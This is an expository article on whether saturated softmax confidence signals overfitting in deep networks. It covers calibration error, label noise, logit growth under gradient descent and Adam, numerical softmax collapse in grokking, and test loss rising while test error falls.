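# Overconfidence and saturated softmax outputs as a sign of overfitting in deep neural networks

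## Softmax confidence, entropy and three meanings of overfitting

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. To train it, engineers collect thousands of examples and label each with its class. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps until the outputs agree with the labels. The goal is for the network to perform well on examples outside the training set. A network has overfitted if it has adapted to accidents of its training examples in ways that worsen its predictions on new ones. This is the loose sense of the word, which also has several competing stricter senses.

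Most classifiers output a probability for every class as well as a predicted class. As a deep network (one with many layers of weights) trains, the probabilities it gives to its training labels climb toward one, and they can keep climbing after it classifies every training example correctly. Researchers have often treated this as a sign of overfitting, but whether the sign is reliable depends a good deal on what "overfitting" means.

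### From logits to probabilities

For each class k the network computes a raw score, the logit zₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change them.

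Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood. For n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ it equals

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The cross-entropy loss on an example is zero when the network assigns probability one to its label, and grows large as that probability nears zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. On a finite training set with one fixed label per image, however, the loss keeps falling as the probabilities assigned to those labels approach one.

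Predictive entropy measures how widely a single output spreads its probability:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln N for N classes, when all classes are equally probable. Some papers divide entropy by ln N so that it ranges from 0 to 1, including *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026).

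Suppose there are ten classes, and one logit leads nine equal rivals. The size of the lead fixes everything else.

| Lead in logits | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Loss if the leading class is the label | Loss if a rival is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 1.89 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 10.00 |

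When the lead grows from 5 to 10, confidence rises by less than 0.06, while entropy falls by a factor of more than seventy. In the last two columns, the same change lowers the loss on a correct prediction by at most 0.06 but raises it on a wrong one by almost 5.

Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. For one example, the gradient on the logit of class k is pₖ − qₖ, where qₖ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class (*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, 2015). If the leading class is the label, the gradient on its logit is −0.55 at a lead of 2 and −0.0004 at a lead of 10. At a lead of 10, the example contributes almost nothing to training, a state called saturation. In *Noisy Softmax*, Chen, Deng and Du (2017) tracked saturation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by averaging the probability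 that a network gave to its training labels. The average rose quickly to almost 0.9 and ended near 1.

A saturated softmax output makes the gradient nearly zero only when the favoured class matches the label. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9996 to "dog" and the label is "cat", the gradient on the "cat" logit is almost −1, which is close to its maximum magnitude. A mislabelled training example therefore continues to affect the weights when the network confidently predicts a class other than its label.

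### Confident and overconfident

A confidence of 0.9996 is no fault in a network that is right 9,996 times in 10,000. The term for this match between stated probability and observed frequency is calibration. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same at every level of confidence p:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

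No finite test set can check this at every p, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error or ECE, works with bins. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals (Guo and colleagues use 15) and sorts the predictions into them by confidence. Within each bin Bₘ it compares the share of correct predictions, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

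ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into two bins. In the first, 800 predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and 90% are correct, a gap of 0.08. In the second, 200 predictions have an average confidence of 0.60 and 55% are correct, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by each bin's share of the predictions, which is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074.

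Because the formula takes absolute values, a high ECE can come from too little confidence as well as too much. Binned estimates are also biased and inconsistent, according to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), meaning that more data may not bring them to the right value. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) reviews one remedy, which is to set the bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. A low ECE also does not mean that a network is useful. If ten classes are equally common, a network that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. Berta and colleagues therefore split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which reflects how well the outputs separate the classes.

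From here on, overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds the share of correct predictions on data outside the training set. This gap can be large. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-100. When they divided all its logits by a single number fitted on held-out data, the ECE dropped to 1.3%. This procedure is called temperature scaling. It cannot change which logit is largest, so the predicted classes stay the same. In the ten-class example, a temperature of 2 reduces a lead of 10 to 5 and a confidence of 0.9996 to 0.943.

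High confidence on the training set, by contrast, may be warranted. A network that gives probability one to training labels it predicts without error is perfectly calibrated on that set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tracked ECE on training and test images while they trained a network on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks. Early on, with test error still above 20%, the ECE was below 0.05 on both sets. The training ECE then went to zero, while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. This is because if a network has a confidence of one in every prediction and gets 15% of new images wrong, its test ECE is 0.15.

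Papers differ in how they use the word "overconfident". *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a network that places all probability on one class in the training set. Under the definition used here, such a network is confident, but whether it is also overconfident depends on how accurate it is on other data.

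### Wrong labels

Training ECE compares predictions with the training labels, some of which may be wrong, and it can't detect those errors. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the reported share of corrupted labels in real data sets as 8.0% to 38.5%. Experimenters mostly corrupt labels themselves so that they know which ones are wrong. The share they replace is the corruption rate, ρ.

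Under uniform noise, a corrupted label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, the true class keeps 60% of its labels and each of the nine others receives about 4.4%. Some papers draw the new label from all N classes, including the true one, which lowers the actual noise rate to ρ(N − 1)/N. With ten classes and ρ = 1, a tenth of the labels would then still be correct by chance, so the same ρ in two papers can mean different fractions of wrong labels.

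Pair-flip noise changes the corrupted labels in each class to one fixed other class. In Baygorrea and Gomes's version, which uses images of handwritten digits, every corrupted 3 is relabeled as a 4 and every corrupted 9 as a 0. They keep ρ below 0.5 so that most images in each class keep their true label. Pair-flip noise crudely models systematic confusion, while uniform noise models carelessness. Real mistakes often also depend on the particular image, and Song and colleagues note that this instance-dependent noise has been studied much less because it is hard to model.

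Under both uniform and pair-flip noise, nothing in an image beyond its true class predicts whether its label is wrong. A network can learn that some 3s are labelled 4, but it cannot learn from the images which ones. If it still reproduces the false labels in its training set, it has memorised them. Baygorrea and Gomes measure this with the memorised fraction, the share of corrupted training examples for which the network predicts the false label. They say a network interpolates once its predictions match 99.9% of the training labels, including the false ones.

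The noise also determines how uncertain an ideal forecaster of the noisy labels should be, assuming that the true class is always clear from the image. At ρ = 0.4 with ten classes, its predictive entropy would be about 1.55 nats under uniform noise and 0.67 nats under pair-flip noise. A network with an entropy near zero is therefore more confident about those labels than the images justify. The entropy would be near zero whether the network had memorised the false labels or was confidently ignoring them.

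### Three things called overfitting

*Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists the belief that zero training loss means overfitting as a common misconception. Training loss alone does not measure how a model performs on new data. Professionals use the term "overfitting" more carefully, but they still apply it to at least three different events.

In the textbook meaning of overfitting, **test error rises**, so the network gets a larger share of unseen examples wrong even as it improves on its training examples. Stern, Corn and Weinshall observe in *Forget Me Not* (2025) that deep networks rarely do this on standard image collections without added label noise. But Prakash and Martin, in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), trained a small network on part of a handwritten-digit set, with no added label noise, for about ten million steps. Test accuracy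 peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about one half, while training accuracy stayed perfect during the decline. Few people train for nearly that long relative to the size of the task, so the result is better evidence that this kind of overfitting can happen than that it is common.

Stern and colleagues use the term "local overfitting" for a network getting worse on some test images during training, even if its overall accuracy improves. They counted the images that a network classified correctly at some stage of training but wrongly at the end, and found some in every setting they tried. Where overall accuracy kept improving, the network had learned to classify more images correctly than it forgot.

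**Test loss rises.** Cross-entropy on unseen data can rise while classification error falls. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, where test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training in which test loss rose. The ten-class table shows how this can happen. If every prediction on 100 test images has a lead of 5 and 80 are correct, the mean loss is 1.06. If every lead rises to 10 and 82 are correct, the mean loss is 1.80, which is 70% higher despite the lower error. Reversing the change would raise test error and lower test loss, so neither quantity can be used as a substitute for the other.

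**The network fits wrong training labels.** This describes the training set and does not determine how well the network does on other data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures, mixed with 1,400 pictures of automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at classifying real cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test error only after they had fitted every random label, and hardly got worse afterwards. The main runs used a squared loss instead of cross-entropy, but further runs with cross-entropy gave results in the same direction.

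A deliberately artificial case separates fitting noise from predicting badly even more clearly. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learners, none of them a deep network, on 4,096 examples with noisy labels. All five fitted practically every training label, yet their excess risk, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, ranged from 0.001 to 0.131. The best learner was designed to return the stored label for any input it has already seen and to take a majority vote among similar training examples for any other input, so the false labels it stores almost never affect its predictions on new inputs. Researchers call overfitting benign when a learner fits noise and still predicts almost as well as possible, tempered when it settles at a fixed excess error, and catastrophic when it fails completely.

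Whether growing confidence is a sign of overfitting therefore depends on which of these events we call overfitting. Growing confidence is linked to rising test loss almost by definition, because cross-entropy is large for confident mistakes. The definitions don't imply a link to rising test error or to the fitting of wrong labels, so only experiments can establish one.

### The claim under test

The suspicion that saturated outputs are linked to overfitting goes back at least to *Rethinking the Inception Architecture*, which warned that assigning full probability to every training label "may result in over-fitting", because a model that learns to do this "is not guaranteed to generalize". The paper gave this possible cause of overfitting as a reason for a new training method. About a year later, Pereyra and colleagues cited the paper but called such outputs "often a symptom of overfitting",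 which makes them an effect instead of a cause. Chen and colleagues again treated saturation as a cause, arguing that examples which saturate early stop guiding the search for good weights. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports and disputes a common belief that networks are overconfident mainly because they are large enough to memorise their training data.

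Together, these ideas amount to the claim that confidence on the training data rises as training continues, that this rise is a sign of the network fitting wrong labels, and that it harms predictions on new data. Each part can fail separately. Confidence may rise just as far on a training set with no wrong labels, a network may fit wrong labels without losing accuracy on new data, and when accuracy does fall, whatever lowered it may also have raised the confidence.

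## Why training keeps pushing predicted probabilities toward one

Confidence on the training data keeps rising because of the form of the cross-entropy loss, whether the labels are right or wrong. Most of the mechanism can be derived in a few lines of calculus.

### The gradient at finite logits

For one example with label y, putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

ℓ = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

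The first term falls one for one as the label's logit rises. When any logit zₖ rises, the second term rises at the rate exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. Together these give the gradient introduced earlier, the predicted probability minus the label's 1 or 0:

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so with two or more classes every pₖ lies strictly between zero and one. The gradient is therefore always negative on the label's logit and positive on every other logit. Raising the label's logit and lowering the others would reduce the loss slightly, however confident the network already is.

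How much further depends on the label's lead over all its rivals combined:

m = z_y − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over the classes other than y

With two classes, this combined lead is the margin. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient on the label's logit is −1/(1 + eᵐ). For large m, both have a magnitude of about e⁻ᵐ, so they shrink tenfold each time m grows by 2.3 but never reach zero.

### Scaling up a network that already fits

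The cheapest way to increase every lead at once is to multiply all the logits by the same number. Starting from a multiplier of 1, the loss on one example changes at the rate

Σₖ pₖ zₖ − z_y

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a scale factor on the logits is the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the label's logit. If the label has the largest logit, the average lies below it and scaling up lowers the loss. If the label's logit lies below the average, scaling up raises the loss. *Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (Salman and Liu, 2019) gives an example with four logits of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by 1.25 lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.42 if the label is the fourth class, and raises it from 2.55 to 2.92 if the label is the first class.

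While a network still misclassifies some training examples, scaling up its logits lowers the loss on the examples it classifies correctly but can raise the loss on the others. Once the network predicts every training label, including the wrong ones, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every example without changing any predicted class.

Enlarging a network's weights can scale up its logits. If a network has L layers, no bias terms (constants added to each layer's output) and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying all its weights by c multiplies every logit by cᴸ. With three layers, weights 10% larger give logits 33% larger. Networks with this property are called homogeneous. In most other networks, scaling up the last layer alone also scales up the logits.

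*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "naïve loss minimization" for lowering the loss by scaling up the logits. In small networks learning arithmetic, the weight updates soon lined up with this scaling direction after the networks had fitted all their training examples. The cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean identical directions).

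### Growth like log t

How fast do the weights grow, and does anything else change while they do? Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered both questions for a linear classifier, the simplest case. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, such a classifier computes the score w·x from a weight vector w and predicts the sign. The theorem assumes that some w classifies every training example correctly, which makes the data linearly separable. It also assumes gradient descent with a small enough fixed step and no penalty on the size of the weights. After t steps,

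w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than ln ln t. The starting point makes no difference to the limiting direction.

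The proof depends on how quickly the exponential shrinks. A confidently classified example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e to the minus its margin. Suppose that weights of length 1 give one example a margin of 1 and another a margin of 2. At length 10 the margins are 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margin. The weight vector becomes a combination of those examples with nonnegative coefficients, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution.

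The weights grow logarithmically because each step lengthens them by an amount that shrinks exponentially with their current length. If g is that length in units of ŵ, the smallest margin is also g, and dg/dt is proportional to e⁻ᵍ. Solving this equation gives g = ln t, up to a constant. The training loss is about e⁻ᵍ, so it falls like 1/t.

The direction improves far more slowly than the loss. Its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln t for almost all data sets. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the distance, and halving it again would take a trillion steps in total. Between a thousand and a million steps, the smallest margin doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, and the lowest confidence on the training set rises from 0.999 to 0.999999.

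The decision boundary can keep improving long after the outputs have saturated, because the same training steps here change both the length of the weights, which determines confidence, and their direction, which determines the predictions. Saturation is therefore not a fault in itself, although Soudry and colleagues show that the longer weights raise the loss on validation examples that the classifier gets wrong.

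However, a wider margin on the training set does not guarantee accuracy on new data. The theorem requires the labels to be separable, but they don't have to be correct. If a classifier can also fit false labels, gradient descent will widen the margin on those too, and confidence will grow at the same logarithmic rate. We therefore cannot tell from this growth alone whether the classifier has fit true labels or false ones.

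### How far the theorem reaches

Soudry and colleagues extend the result to softmax outputs with many classes, where each class has its own weight vector and all of them grow like ln t. The result also applies to the last layer of a deep network if the layers beneath it eventually stop changing and produce separable features, but in ordinary training all the layers change together.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study homogeneous networks. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is fitted, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The weights grow like (ln t)^(1/L), which is slower in deeper networks, but the logits scale with the L-th power of the weights, so they still grow roughly like ln t. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for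 a maximum margin but, unlike in the linear case, may not have the largest margin.

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that the direction gradient descent finds also depends on how quickly the loss falls toward zero as the margin grows. Gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction if the loss falls faster than every inverse power of the margin, but can miss it if the loss falls only like an inverse power. Among the losses they analysed, gradient descent with a fixed step size converges fastest on exponential losses such as cross-entropy, though still slowly.

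The choice of optimiser has a larger effect. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so steadily shrinking gradients do not by themselves make the steps shrink. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that Adam also maximises a margin on a linear classifier, but with the size of the weights measured by the largest single weight instead of by their Euclidean length. Adam approaches its maximum margin much faster than gradient descent does. If the learning rate, which scales each step, falls like 1/√t, their bound on the training loss falls exponentially in √t. The smallest margin therefore grows at least in proportion to √t, and confidence saturates far earlier than under plain gradient descent.

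Zhang and colleagues' proof leaves out ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor for stability. They note that earlier work shows that, with ε included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and converges to the Euclidean margin. They argue that people seldom train for long enough to see this, and their simulations with ε match their theory. The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, given one example per step, converges to the Euclidean margin instead. For networks trained with Adam on small batches, then, theory supports the claim that logits grow better than it supports any claim about which boundary the networks end up with.

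### When the gradient really is zero

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, which is much finer near 0 than near 1. The standard calculation of softmax contains the sum 1 + e⁻ᵐ. In the usual 32-bit format, this sum rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed probability of the label is then 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the label's logit are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

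The threshold is roughly the number of significant binary digits times ln 2. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives it for three common formats.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Combined lead m at which the gradient vanishes | Distance of confidence from 1 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
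| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is the label. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but two standard software libraries return zero.

Rounding removes only the gradient on the label's logit. The gradients on the rival logits are close to 0, where the format can still represent tiny numbers, so they remain positive. In exact arithmetic the gradients on all the logits sum to zero, but after rounding they no longer do. According to *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the leftover gradients push the average of the last layer's weight vectors in one direction and the average of the features in the opposite direction, and each drift strengthens the other. Under the assumptions of their proof, both averages grow exponentially, far faster than ln t. They offer this as a reason real networks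 often grow faster than the theorem predicts.

### How saturation can halt delayed generalisation

Rounding most affects what a network does after it has fitted its training set. On some tasks, a network fits every training example early, performs at chance on new ones for thousands of steps, and then rather suddenly learns to get them right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The standard example is addition modulo a prime. Prieto and colleagues mostly used 113, so the network is given two numbers below 113 and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and in the main experiments the networks trained on 40% of them and were tested on the rest.

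Grokking on this task usually needs weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks without it, varied the numerical precision of the softmax, and recorded the share of training examples whose gradient had rounded to zero. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when this rounding set in, which happened sooner in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and sooner still in 16-bit. With the 40% training set, the rounding set in before test accuracy had improved, even in 64-bit.

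Because the timing alone could be a coincidence, the researchers also intervened in training. In a network that was partway through generalising, they cut off the gradient from the correct classes from training pass 6,000 on. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had in the collapsed runs. To test the reverse, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which prevents the rounding. Networks that had been stuck at chance on the 40% training set now generalised without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially, so large weights did not in themselves prevent generalisation.

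Barron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by keeping softmax but calculating it more accurately. On a related task, a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both climbed to 61% test accuracy. Once the margins reached the 32-bit threshold, the standard version dropped to 23%, while the corrected one rose to 85%.

This drop came from a sudden jump in the training loss. While the gradients are near zero, Adam's running averages shrink too. If an example then falls back below the threshold, its gradient reappears and Adam divides it by a very small number. Liu and colleagues measured updates more than 40 times their usual size at such moments. The jumps do not always hurt, though. In the group's runs on modular division, each jump coincided with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Barron and colleagues think the outcome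 depends on what else controls the size of the weights. In some networks, a jump that inflates the weights acts as an unintended reduction in the learning rate.

Saturation can slow generalisation well before anything rounds to zero. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) held the overall size of the weights fixed throughout training. Raising that size by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which restored their original scale. This removed 83% of the extra delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97, while the time taken to fit the training set hardly changed. Truong classes weights of this size as free of rounding to zero, so the small gradients of saturated examples seem to be enough to cause the delay. Under a squared loss, where fixed targets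 limit the size of the outputs, the logit scale barely moved and could not account for the delay.

Saturation does harm in these experiments, much as Chen and colleagues suspected. A collapsed network with perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy can learn the rule when given a different softmax, even though it looks like a textbook case of overfitting. But these are small, noise-free arithmetic tasks that networks can memorise very easily. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input code for each number with a compact string of 14 random bits, which is harder to memorise from, training and test accuracy rose together.

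Rounding also occurs in more ordinary training, with less dramatic effects. Liu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and after a million steps about half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had zero loss. These were highly predictable, such as "org" in "example.org". Neither network showed the sudden jumps in loss, because the remaining examples still produced gradients. Computing the language model's loss in 64-bit arithmetic even made its logits grow more, to an average of 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in 32-bit. Liu and colleagues attribute that growth to the very uneven frequencies of words. Barron and colleagues say that margins as extreme as those in their own experiments are uncommon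 in large-scale training.

### What speeds up or limits the growth

The logarithmic rate arises because the steps shrink along with the gradient, so larger steps can speed up convergence. Nacson and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with an exponential loss, dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the convergence of the margin from 1/ln t to ln t/√t. Lyu and Li tried a similar idea on a network that classified handwritten digits, raising the learning rate as the training loss fell. After 10,000 passes through the data, the network was extremely saturated, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, and its normalised margin was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate.

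Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If such a layer stands just before the output layer, enlarging the weights beneath it leaves the logits unchanged and makes each later step smaller relative to those weights. The output layer's own weights can still grow. Liu and colleagues found that they grew considerably larger when each example's features were normalised separately (layer normalisation). Normalising across a batch of examples just before the output layer (batch normalisation) substantially slowed the late growth, because it subtracts the shared average that rounding error adds to. Batch normalisation can also change the decision boundary. For linear models, *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (2023) proves that it leads toward equal margins for all training examples instead of the largest minimum margin, and that this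 convergence is much faster than 1/ln t.

Weight decay directly opposes scaling up the weights and can stop the lead from growing. Barron and colleagues worked out where this happens under AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. As long as a gradient is much larger than ε, Adam takes a nearly full-sized step however small the gradient is. Once the gradient falls below ε, the steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. The gradient falls like e⁻ᵐ as the combined lead m grows, so the balance comes at a lead of about ln(1/ε). With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, and they measured 17.9 on modular addition. With an ε of 10⁻¹² they predicted 27.6 and measured 27.4. Without weight decay the lead kept rising past these values.

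A logit lead of 17.9 still gives a confidence within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of one. In this setting, weight decay limited how large the logits grew, but the outputs were still saturated, and test accuracy reached 100%.

In Prakash and Martin's very long digit-classification runs, the weights grew continuously and test accuracy eventually collapsed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a small amount of weight decay, the weights levelled off and test accuracy stayed near its peak. This fits the idea that unchecked weight growth eventually does damage, but weight decay affects more than the size of the weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

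For large language models, most of the evidence concerns the weights rather than the confidence. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) warns that much of the early work on weight decay does not apply to them because it used small image datasets with mostly clean labels, where overfitting was the main concern. The timing of the decay also matters. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a language model with 1.4 billion weights had weight decay only early in training. When the decay ended, its weight norms (the overall size of its weights) were 12–16% of those in a run without decay, and they were still only 60–66% at the end of training.

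The learning-rate schedule also interacts with weight decay. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that under constant weight decay, the weight norm fell by roughly 60% from its early peak as the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its maximum, while scaled weight decay kept it almost flat. Smaller weights may not lower confidence in such models, because normalisation layers can cancel the effect of the size of the weights beneath them.

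## Rising test loss with falling test error

Test loss can rise while test error falls because larger logits may add more loss on examples the network still misclassifies than is removed by correcting others.

### Three training runs

Much of the later work on this pattern starts from a training curve that Guo and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips randomly chosen layers during training. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Test loss and test error both dropped at epoch 250. The loss then climbed for the rest of the run, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had become more accurate "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". In their view, large networks do overfit, but the overfitting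 shows up in the probabilities rather than the predicted classes. The curve shows that the two changes happened together, but it doesn't show whether the network had to give up good probabilities to become more accurate.

Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern with a constant learning rate. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with no weight decay or other regularisation.

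| Epoch | Size of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

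Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by more than a quarter. Most of the accuracy gain came before epoch 400. After that, the loss rose by another 0.41 and the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to mean much in one run. The late part of this run is therefore good evidence that loss can rise substantially without hurting accuracy, but weaker evidence that accuracy keeps improving.

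The table also puts an upper limit on the average loss for misclassified images. Because the loss on correct predictions can't be negative, this limit is the validation loss divided by the validation error, which is 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000. If correct predictions contributed almost nothing to the loss by epoch 4,000, the network was typically giving the true class of a misclassified image a probability of about two in a million.

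Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured which test images caused the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after epochs 150 and 250. At every epoch they averaged the loss separately over the test images the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. After epoch 150 the overall test loss rose markedly, but the average over correctly classified images kept falling, so they attribute the whole increase to the misclassified ones. Predictive entropy fell in both groups throughout training, so the network became more confident in its mistakes as well as in its correct predictions. The expected calibration error on the test set also rose after epoch 150.

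Comparing these groups over time is complicated because images move between them. If a network corrects its easier mistakes, the remaining mistakes are harder, and their average loss rises even if no single image's loss does. But moving images between groups cannot raise the average over the whole test set. That average did rise, so the loss on some images must have grown.

Mukhoti and colleagues think the growing weights were a key cause. Around the time the test loss began to rise, this network's last-layer weights grew larger than those of networks trained with focal loss, which reduces the influence of confident examples. They also tested stopping earlier. The checkpoint with the lowest calibration error on validation data was better calibrated on the test set too, but its test error was significantly higher, so no epoch was best for both.

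### One wrong prediction is enough

For a linear classifier, Soudry and colleagues could prove that the rise must come. After t steps of gradient descent on separable data, the weights are roughly ŵ ln t, where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. Take a validation example that ŵ places on the wrong side of the boundary, with a score of −a. After t steps its score is about −a ln t, and its loss is

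ln(1 + e^(a ln t)) = ln(1 + tᵃ) ≈ a ln t

A correctly classified example with a score of b has a loss of ln(1 + t⁻ᵇ), which shrinks toward zero as t grows, while the losses on misclassified examples keep growing. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss therefore eventually grows at least as fast as ln t.

One mistake may take a very long time to matter. With a = 1, a misclassified example has a loss of about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. In a validation set of 10,000 examples, this would add 0.0007 and then 0.0014 to the average loss, too little to see on a graph. If 900 examples were misclassified with the same losses, they would add 0.62 and then 1.24. The loss therefore climbs more steeply when test error is higher, and a network with 9% error can show a large rise without making any new mistakes.

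Soudry and colleagues say the increase "does not actually represent the model getting worse", only its weights getting larger. They advise using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. The corollary supports their explanation better than their advice, because it proves that the loss would rise even if the decision boundary did not change, but not that the boundary is improving.

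### Calibration error and refinement error

A two-class example with round numbers shows how much of a rise can come from confidence alone. Suppose a network is right on 90% of new examples and always has a confidence of 0.9. Its loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

After more training it is right on 92% of them, but its confidence is now 0.999 every time. The loss has risen by 70%:

−0.92 ln 0.999 − 0.08 ln 0.001 = 0.554

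Replacing each 0.999 with 0.92, without changing the predicted classes, lowers the loss to 0.279, which is less than it was at the start. The extra training had improved the network, but excessive confidence hid the improvement. The more accurate network would have had a lower loss than the original at any confidence from 0.92 up to about 0.978. To match the original loss at a confidence of 0.999, it would have needed an accuracy of about 95.3%.

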